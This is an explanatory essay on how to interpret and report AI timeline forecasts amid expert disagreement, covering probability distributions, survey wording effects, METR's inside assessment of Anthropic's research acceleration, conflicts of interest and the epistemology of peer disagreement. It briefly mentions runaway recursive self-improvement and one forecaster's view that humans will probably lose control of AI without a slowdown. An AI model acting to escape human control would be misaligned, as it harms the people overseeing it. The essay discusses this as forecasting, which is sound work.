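# How to hold and report AI timeline forecasts when experts disagree

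## What an AI timeline says and how far experts disagree

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as the ability to do any job that a person can do remotely. Forecasters make timelines by surveying AI researchers, running prediction markets, extrapolating trends in computing power and test scores, or building mathematical models of how research will speed up once AI does part of it. The most discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks, though forecasters define it in different ways. Governments, AI companies and research funders plan around these forecasts, but experts disagree by decades, and years of argument have not resolved the disagreement.

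Suppose a government official asks a researcher who has followed the debate closely when AI will match the top human experts. One well-informed colleague would say next year, while another, who has read the same papers, would say the 2050s. The researcher cannot wait for them to agree, and answering "nobody knows" would leave out much of what she knows.

### One forecast, several dates

A single year would be a poor forecast even if experts agreed. A timeline is better understood as a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the dates when the milestone might arrive and the possibility that it never does. Here is an invented example for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work.

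| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 13% | 28% |
| 2030 | 11% | 39% |
| 2031 | 9% | 48% |
| 2032 | 7% | 55% |
| 2033–2035 | 12% | 67% |
| 2036–2040 | 12% | 79% |
| 2041–2050 | 8% | 87% |
| 2051–2060 | 5% | 92% |
| 2061–2100 | 4% | 96% |
| After 2100, or never | 4% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely date, here 2029. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, here 2032, when the running total passes 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely. Here that is from the middle of 2028 to the end of 2056, assuming the probability is spread evenly within each row.

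These numbers differ because the distribution has a long right tail. The milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed indefinitely, so most of the uncertainty is on the late side. Someone who holds this distribution can truthfully name 2029 as the most likely year and still give a 72% chance that the milestone arrives later or never. The average is a worse summary than the mode or the median. It is about 2036 if we count only the cases where the milestone arrives by 2100, and it has no finite value if "never" has any probability.

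The late end of the interval is also the least reliable figure. Moving five percentage points of probability from 2030–2032 to the bottom row leaves the mode at 2029 and the median within 2032, but it moves the 90% date from 2056 to about 2090. Few people can tell whether their probability for "not this century" is 4% or 9%, so a thirty-year difference between two forecasters' upper bounds may reflect very little disagreement.

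### Credence, belief and peers

Each running total in the table is a credence, a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The person who holds this distribution has a credence of 0.55 that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2032. Outright belief, by contrast, means taking the claim to be true and reasoning from there. She might have a credence of 0.87 in arrival by 2050 and still not believe it outright, since she would still plan for the possibility that it hasn't happened by then. In ordinary speech, "I think we'll have it by 2032" could mean a credence slightly above one half or a settled conviction, and the official on the phone will plan differently depending on which one he hears.

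Philosophers call someone your epistemic peer on a question if that person is about as competent as you and about as familiar with the evidence. On AI timelines, a colleague who has read what the researcher has read and has been right about as often is her peer. She cannot attribute a peer's disagreement to ignorance. One of the two has probably made a mistake, and it isn't obvious which.

It is hard to say who counts as a peer in AI forecasting. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, while superforecasters have outstanding records of predicting world events but no special knowledge of AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other. They also report that colleagues with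 similar training, the same employer and the same data often disagree widely about timelines. The disagreement between the researcher's two colleagues is therefore realistic, and she cannot assume that one of them has simply missed something.

### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

The boldest of the prominent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect this in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development much. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all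 tasks. They put the chance of that before 2028 at 35–65%.

The second milestone is very close to what the official asked about, and even this group gives it roughly even odds for 2027. A hurried reader could take the post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", as expressing firm belief in a date for every milestone.

An estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, changed the group's views more than any other evidence. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one the group now infers was under 4% in the most aggressive of its own model-based forecasts.

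Other people read the same evidence but stopped short of the same conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the direction of the update but put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, though that wording gives an earliest date without giving the most likely one. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a personal forecast of roughly the end of 2027 for AI at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. These people differ by a year or two and come from a fairly small community.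 Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that many premises of the most alarmed forecasters remain hotly contested outside it.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by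 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The words "supposing that happens" mean that the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI happening at all. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that AGI happens gives an unconditional chance of only 40% by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which a straight line between the published points puts at about 2057. This calculation is rough, because the median respondent on one question need not be the median respondent on the other. The same method gives about a 20% chance by 2039, whereas the AI Futures Project gives at least 35% before 2028.

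The definitions differ, but mostly in ways that should make the panel's date earlier. A system that beats top experts at virtually everything would also beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks, so the panel gave a later date for a lower level of skill. Its conditions about cost, commercial release and the agreement of a majority could add some delay, but hardly decades. The survey also closed six months before METR published, and some panelists would presumably answer differently now. Even so, a large part of the gap looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

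Insiders and the public also disagree. In August 2026, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. (The public figure was 44% in a September survey of 7,613 adults.) These percentages measure how many people expect the discovery, not how confident each person is, so the 91% is not a probability. A Nobel-level discovery is also a far narrower milestone than AI that outperforms experts across the board.

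Anthropic's staff and the public roughly agree about what AI can do now but disagree about the next few years. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thinks present systems can design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff, but only 38% of the public, expect AI to carry out research on its own by 2027. That agreement about present systems is a reason to doubt that the staff expect more because they see more of what AI can already do. The staff may have a better sense of the pace of progress, but they also work for a company whose value depends on what people expect of AI, and we cannot tell from the poll how much each explains the gap.

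These dates don't all refer to the same event, so it would be a mistake to combine them into one range of expert opinion. Mowshowitz lists several events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the first system with a given capability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it enters wide use, and when it measurably changes the economy or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Wording also affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two descriptions of machines that outdo people were 69 years apart.

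*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions the institute's panel had answered by then, roughly half of the total variation came from experts disagreeing with one another and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A researcher who reports only one expert's honest distribution therefore captures about half of the variance. The standard deviation for the whole panel would be larger by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two.

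### Why argument has not settled it

In most fields with professional forecasters, a dispute like this would shrink as results came in. Weather forecasters learn by the next evening whether they were right. AGI is a one-time event that has not happened, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it, and Sarma and colleagues treat this as the central weakness of AGI forecasting. (Their review is not systematic, and language models did most of the drafting, with RAND staff directing and checking the work.) They also cite a discouraging analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of predictions that had already failed.

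Forecasters have track records on shorter-term questions. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. This is a reason to give superforecasters' long-range dates less deference than their reputation suggests. But the groups that did best won't necessarily do best over 18 years, because skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to a vaguer and more distant event.

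Forecasters also have no agreed precedent to reason from. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, and a forecaster who sees AI as another general-purpose technology will expect something similar for its economic effects. Others will expect shorter delays because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Each comparison is apt in some respects, but forecasters disagree about which respects matter, and the historical cases don't resolve that disagreement.

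Mathematical models also depend on judgment, because forecasters have to choose the inputs. Some models estimate when computers will match the processing power of the human brain, but estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to such figures can move the forecast by decades. Some newer models rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon would be enough and whether the doublings will continue at the same pace.

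The second choice matters more than it seems to. Suppose the milestone is ten doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, ten take 70 months. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take about 46 months, and the horizon would in theory become infinite within 70 months. Past data may fit both curves fairly well. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should steepen as computing power and algorithms improve, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They add that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. Partly for these reasons, they looked for other measures.

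The other measures also require judgment. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues applied several methods to much the same evidence. Extrapolating from people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028, though such reports may overstate the speed-up. Using only the runs of the group's full model that matched their estimate of the current speed-up gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. The choice of method shifted the forecast by about a year even though the data and most of the assumptions were the same, but that is a small difference compared with the gap between this group and the panel.

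Outsiders cannot check some of the evidence. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. One sceptic replied that the report was "missing too much". People who have seen the data and people who have not are no longer peers in the strict sense, because they do not share the same evidence, and those who have not seen it must decide how far to trust those who have.

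RAND's reviewers still rate the general direction of the forecasts as a robust signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates. They rate specific dates low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not which date will prove accurate. The reviewers also say the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone would not end the disagreement, and they warn that the uncertainty may last beyond the point when important decisions have to be made.

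If they are right, the dispute will probably go on until AGI arrives or plainly fails to. The shorter forecasts will also be tested sooner. A forecast for 2027 can be checked within thirteen months, unless a deliberate slowdown removes the condition attached to it. Unless the milestone comes early, a median of 2050 can go unrefuted for 25 years.

### What the researcher has to decide

Before the researcher answers the official, she has to find out whether her two colleagues are timing the same milestone and, if they are, which premise they disagree about. She must then decide how far to move her own estimate toward theirs. Once she has a probability distribution, she has to decide whether it justifies believing in a date, only speculating about one, or suspending judgment. She must decide separately what she may tell others, because asserting a forecast invites them to rely on it in a way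 that offering it as speculation does not.

Then she must choose her words and numbers with some care for how readers will interpret them, since many took *AI 2027* as a firmer prediction than intended. The official has to act before the experts settle their disagreement, and so needs more from her than a date. As the years in her table pass, she will have to check what she said against what happened and reconsider whom she trusts.

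## Finding out what the experts disagree about

The researcher's two colleagues gave dates about 25 years apart, but she doesn't yet know whether they disagree. They may have different milestones in mind or have answered different questions about the same milestone. If they do disagree, one of them may have seen evidence that the other hasn't, or may benefit when people believe in an early date. She should find out why their dates differ before moving her own estimate toward either of them, because if they answered different questions, a date halfway between theirs wouldn't answer either question.

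### Different milestones

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and asked when machines would outdo people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which drew answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked one group when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore how soon anyone would adopt it.

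The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. The gap between the two was more than sixty years in all three surveys. This is strange because an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task they can do every job, and full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

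Grace and colleagues do not know why the two groups gave such different dates. Before the question about all occupations, they asked respondents about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing specific jobs may have made the obstacles more vivid. They also told only the "tasks" group to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Some respondents may have counted physical work under occupations but not under tasks, or pictured employers replacing their staff, despite the instructions. Some of these explanations imply that the two groups were forecasting different events, and others that they were reacting to the wording. In either case, averaging 2047 and 2116 would not produce a meaningful forecast.

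Respondents gave these dates in the autumn of 2023, so nobody should quote 2047 as what AI researchers think today. But the gap appeared among people in the same field, answering in the same months, with definitions more careful than most of us use in conversation. If one of the researcher's colleagues is thinking of "human-level AI" and the other of "AI that can do any job", wording alone could explain much of the 25-year difference.

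She can find out what her colleagues disagree about by asking them about a borderline case. Suppose a company has a system that can do every desk job but cannot wire a house, and it has not released the system. Has the milestone arrived? If one colleague says yes and the other says no, they have been forecasting different events, and she can ask both for the date they expect a system like this to exist. Asking them whether they agree won't reveal this. Grace et al. asked 671 respondents how much their views on the date of high-level machine intelligence differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although the individual forecasts ranged widely.

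### Different questions about one milestone

Even for the same milestone, experts' forecasts can depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half for the probability by set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34, which is 2040 and 2057 counting from 2023.

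The combined forecast for this milestone had moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey, after a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. But the form of the question made a bigger difference than the year of the survey. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

The researcher can ask each colleague for a median arrival year and also for the probability of arrival by a given year. Someone who names 2040 as her median, but gives only a 30% chance of arrival by 2040, does not have one settled forecast. The gap between her two answers may be at least as large as the gap between her forecasts and other people's.

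A reported percentage is sometimes not the probability it appears to be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer, does years of research in days or weeks, beats any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%. A critic pointed out online that respondents had instead predicted what percentage of the panelists would say, when the time came, that each scenario was the closest match to reality.

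An expert's answer can be very different from her probability for the scenario. Suppose she is sure that AI in 2030 will land midway between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and expects the panelists to split evenly over which is closer. She should answer 50% for "rapid", even though she gives no chance to the world that the rapid scenario describes. Her answer equals her probability for the scenario only if she expects one of the three to come true more or less as written and nearly everyone to recognise it. The answers for "slow" and "rapid" also include outcomes more extreme than those scenarios describe. Someone who expects AI to stall next year has to answer "slow", so the 28% includes futures much slower than the slow scenario.

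By the critic's account, Connacher Murphy of the institute agreed that nobody should state the percentages without the "best matching" qualifier, and promised to add it to the panel's report. One of the panel's own forecasters admitted misreading the question. Another commentator, with no tie to the institute, thought the summary only slightly inaccurate. He argued that if respondents had found even the slow scenario too fast, they would have put more weight on that scenario. The critic replied that nobody can tell from the answers how a differently worded question would have come out. That seems right, but it also means the critic can't say how far the figures would have moved. The figures may be decent evidence of what the experts expect, but they aren't the experts' probabilities for the three scenarios.

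The institute's later question about AGI, which produced the median of 2050, avoids most of this. The institute asked how likely the panel was to reach a majority verdict by a given date, so the answer is a probability, though of a verdict rather than of AGI itself. Before using anyone else's number, it helps to write it out as a full sentence, with the event, the deadline and any conditions, and ask the forecaster whether she accepts it.

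### Evidence that only some people have seen

Even when the two colleagues are answering the same question, they may have different evidence if one of them works at an AI company. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed rests largely on data that almost nobody else has seen. METR had about eleven weeks inside the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its staff examined figures on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. But Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on hidden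 material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even if the company's reasons are good, outsiders still have to form an opinion without the redacted material.

The hidden data changed what a reasonable person could conclude. Earlier in 2026, Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and found it too early to tell whether progress was accelerating. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large training run might have explained it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from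 a faster build-up of training compute, so it could rule out one version of that explanation. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off step with no lasting change in pace. In his view, the unreleased models make that argument untenable. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

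So the outsider is not the insider's peer on whether Anthropic's research has sped up, and she should mostly defer to him. His opinion is evidence about data she can't see, and he would learn little from hers.

But an Anthropic employee's advantage is limited, because the data cover one company over a short period, and mainly tasks whose results are easy to check. The date of AGI also depends on obstacles that nobody has met yet and on how well skill at such tasks carries over to other work. The employee has much less of a head start on those questions, so an outsider who knows less about recent progress can still be the employee's peer on long-range forecasts.

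The redactions also remove information that forecasters need. Anthropic withheld what might help a competitor go faster, which would naturally include the causes of the speed-up and whatever might limit it. Mowshowitz reports that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can rely on METR's account of the present pace, but they need to know about the bottlenecks to project that pace forward. METR did say that it saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

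Full access would not have settled everything either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's own team, whose members had access to the same internal data. These are close to disagreements between peers in the strict sense.

Some inside evidence is also poor. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey was little evidence of the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. In October, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Employees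 gave the figures in informal polls with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Engineers know better than anyone what they did in a given week, but they are much less able to judge how long it would have taken them without AI.

### People who gain from an early date

The colleague who says "next year" might own shares in an AI company. Should that count against the forecast?

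One reason to discount what company leaders say is that they raise money on the promise of powerful AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was going through its data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a "country of geniuses in a data center" is 90% likely within ten years and may well come within a few. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, observes that Anthropic's actions don't fully reflect this optimism, and that an earlier prediction of Amodei's about AI-written code was wrong. People who spend less than their forecasts seem to call for may not hold those forecasts firmly.

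Mowshowitz also gives an innocent explanation for the spending, though. A company growing tenfold a year can go under by building slightly too much, slightly too early, even if its leaders are right about where things are heading. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told 80,000 Hours that the leaders' statements might be largely marketing hype, but that many researchers at the companies believe them, and so do many people outside. The outsiders' belief matters more here, since the employees have a stake too. All this counts against the charge of lying, but it doesn't show whether the believers are right.

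The best evidence against a simple theory of hype is that Anthropic has also understated its progress. KSL reports that METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In a risk report, unlike an investor pitch, slower progress is the more comfortable finding. So the researcher should ask what a speaker gains from making a particular statement to a particular audience, and not assume that the bias always runs toward early dates.

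An example with invented numbers shows how to discount a prediction for self-interest. Suppose she is at 50% on whether a company's private evidence points to AGI within five years. Its chief executive would predict AGI within five years with 90% probability if the evidence did point that way, and with 60% probability if it didn't. Hearing the prediction should then move her from 50% to 60%. A disinterested person with the same access might make the prediction 90% of the time in the first case and only 20% in the second, which would move her to about 82%. The executive's prediction should move her less, but it still doesn't take her below 50%. Self-interest weakens testimony, but people often wrongly treat self-interested testimony as evidence for the opposite view.

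Self-interest doesn't weaken an argument either. If the executive points to a trend that she can check herself, she should check it and disregard the shares. She should apply the same test to everyone. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, so it may hesitate to offend them.

### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil part

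On November 27, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo, who expects the transformation very soon, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who mostly doesn't. The two identified their main disagreement within minutes.

Patel asked why extreme superintelligence was unlikely to come soon. Erdil answered that people differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, computing power stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems use the computing power more efficiently to do AI research. That research produces still better systems, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify giving this scenario a high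 probability. He put it at 10–20% over the next three years and said Kokotajlo would put it above 50%.

Kokotajlo first corrected Patel, who had attributed to him the view that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo's claim was that humans will probably lose control unless somebody substantially slows the companies down. He then forecast that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might come in 2028 or 2029. Once it happens, he said, progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot, "as Ege was describing". He said present weaknesses, such as how much data AI systems need to learn, should then disappear fairly quickly.

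So they agree on how the mechanism would work and both give it a probability well above zero, but they differ over how likely it is. Their percentages alone would not have shown that they agree on the mechanism, or which step a forecaster doubts. If we take Erdil's figure as 15%, it could come from an 80% chance that AI research is automated within three years and a 19% chance that a runaway follows, or from a 30% chance of automation and a 50% chance of a runaway. Someone with the first set of estimates doubts the feedback loop more than the timing of automation, and the second set reverses this. Erdil's own explanation suggests doubt about the loop.

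The same exercise clarifies Kokotajlo's position. If "slightly more likely than not" means a 55% chance that research is automated in 2027, and the chance of a large acceleration afterwards is 70%, the chance of both is just under 40%. Over three years the chance of automation might be 80%, which would raise the chance of both to 56% and fit the "over 50%" that Erdil attributed to him.

Patel's written introduction to the episode is less careful, and a researcher who quoted only that would slightly misstate both Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views. Patel puts Erdil at "around 20%" and Kokotajlo at "higher than 50%" for an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. That is a somewhat different event, and its deadline is 25 months away instead of 36. At a constant rate, 20% in 25 months would mean about 27% in 36, which is above the range that Erdil gave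 aloud. Patel also writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, which is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo's opening statement.

Moving from 15% to 55% multiplies the odds by about seven, so Erdil would need to see evidence seven times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong. That is strong evidence, but a year of watching automated research at work could supply it. According to Patel's introduction, the two agreed that the difference in probability isn't huge, and that on either figure the world needs a plan that makes sense. The introduction also gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Reporting only the dates, "2027" and "2040", would make their views look much more opposed than they are.

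### The disputes that remain

Take away the confusions about milestones and percentages, allow for unequal evidence and for self-interest, and people still disagree about how AI will develop.

Experts disagree about whether automated research compounds. Suppose AI doubles the speed of a company's research. If the next improvement of the same size is 1.5 times as hard to find, it takes three quarters as long as the last one, and progress speeds up. If it is three times as hard, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled in speed fits both cases, because a single doubling could be the start of a runaway or a one-off gain. The finding is also a poor test of whether software alone could produce a runaway. METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of training compute, but compute could still have been growing at its usual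 rate, and Erdil's scenario holds it fixed. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites a study which found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed big increases in computing power to develop and confirm. If that remains true, a shortage of chips could hold back a company even if it had a million AI researchers. Those who expect a runaway reply that such researchers might find ways to learn more from smaller experiments.

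People also disagree about whether gains on benchmarks carry over to real work. The worry is old. By 2018 language models had passed human scores on a test of reading comprehension and, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls, were still useless for most tasks. Developers can train a model most easily where a computer can check the answer. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that ordinary jobs are seldom like that. The tasks overlap, feedback conflicts, and much of the work depends on context that nobody has written down. METR concedes that its estimate of Anthropic's progress could have the same flaw, since the index behind it measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. (It could also be too low, if automating more of the research speeds things up further.)

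Disputes about benchmarks are partly separate from disputes about when AGI will arrive, so an expert who doubts the benchmarks may still expect AGI soon. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel largely agrees about today's models, having argued for a year and a half that their inability to learn on the job limits what they can do. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030, reasoning that AI research may be one of the easier jobs to automate, because so much of it consists of code and measurable results, and that automated researchers could then fix whatever keeps AI from doing the other jobs.

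Much therefore depends on whether AI research is more like a benchmark or more like an ordinary job. The researcher's colleague who forecasts the 2050s may accept every figure METR published but think that the hard part of research is choosing which problem to work on, where no test gives a quick answer. The colleague who forecasts next year may agree that today's models do ordinary jobs poorly. Neither lacks information that the other could simply provide. In disagreements like this, the researcher has to decide how much a peer's opinion should change her own.

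## Combining your own estimate with those of other experts

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how much two peers who disagree should each revise their views, mostly using cases much simpler than AI. Conciliationists think each should move toward the other, and the strictest think they should meet in the middle. Critics reply that one peer may have read the evidence correctly, and that meeting in the middle discards that correct reading.

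### The case for giving a peer equal weight

Five friends are splitting a restaurant bill, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right in about half of their disagreements. Neither has had more wine. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that the friend who got $43 should now be about equally confident in the two figures. He extends this to questions of judgment. If two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, each should move toward the other's figure.

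The friend who got $43 can't argue that the other friend must be wrong because the share is $43. That would use the disputed calculation to decide who miscalculated. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 has to explain the disagreement without relying on her own reasoning about the matter in dispute. She could dismiss an answer of $450 because it is more than the whole bill, and checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, but she can't dismiss $45 on those grounds.

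In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends equal weight with a different argument. Two friends who regard each other as equally good judges watch a long series of close horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose one friend is 70% confident in her own verdict each time they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will conclude that she was right about 70 times and her friend about 30 times, and therefore that she is the better judge. It is absurd for her to conclude this without learning who won any of the races.

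Long-range AI forecasters argue for years about AGI without seeing a result. A forecaster who gives herself the benefit of the doubt in every argument will come to believe that she has unusually good judgment, even though no events have supported that belief.

The equal weight view lets you give some advisers more weight than others, rather than always taking a simple average. In Elga's full statement of the view, when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of that kind. You can consider how tired each of you was or how absurd the other's answer seemed, but not the details of your own reasoning. If the researcher would have expected a chip engineer to be right in 80% of their disagreements about chip supply, she should be 80% confident that the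 engineer is right when they disagree about it. She might still treat the same engineer as a peer, or as less than a peer, on when AGI will arrive.

Elga thinks that following this everywhere wouldn't leave people without opinions on contested subjects, because they seldom regard their opponents on such subjects as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment, so even setting aside abortion itself, she expects Beth to be wrong more often than she is. Ann can't set aside all of these related issues either, because too little of her moral outlook would remain for her to judge Beth with.

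People who disagree about timelines could use this argument against each other. A forecaster who expects runaway progress from automated research will think that a sceptic is also wrong about benchmarks, bottlenecks and the lessons of electrification. But the argument works only when people disagree about many related issues. If Ann and Beth agreed on most things and differed over a few linked issues, Elga thinks, Ann might well have to give Beth's view significant weight. Kokotajlo and Erdil are much closer to that case, since they agree on how a runaway would work but disagree about how likely it is. The researcher can also use neutral evidence, such as a colleague's record on short-term AI questions, to assess that colleague's judgment without first deciding who is right about 2040.

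### Why the original evidence still counts

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two peers who study the same evidence and give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But suppose the evidence makes the hypothesis quite unlikely, and the second person gave it 0.2 because she saw this. Kelly finds it implausible that she should move as far as the person who made the mistake, as though the evidence stopped mattering once both had formed an opinion.

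A more worrying case is when two peers misread the same evidence in the same direction. Suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, so they split the difference and settle on 0.8. If splitting the difference were enough to make an opinion reasonable, their 0.8 would be reasonable, even though neither of them has a good argument for it. This matters for AI timelines because forecasters with similar views often work together, read one another and check their numbers against those of their friends.

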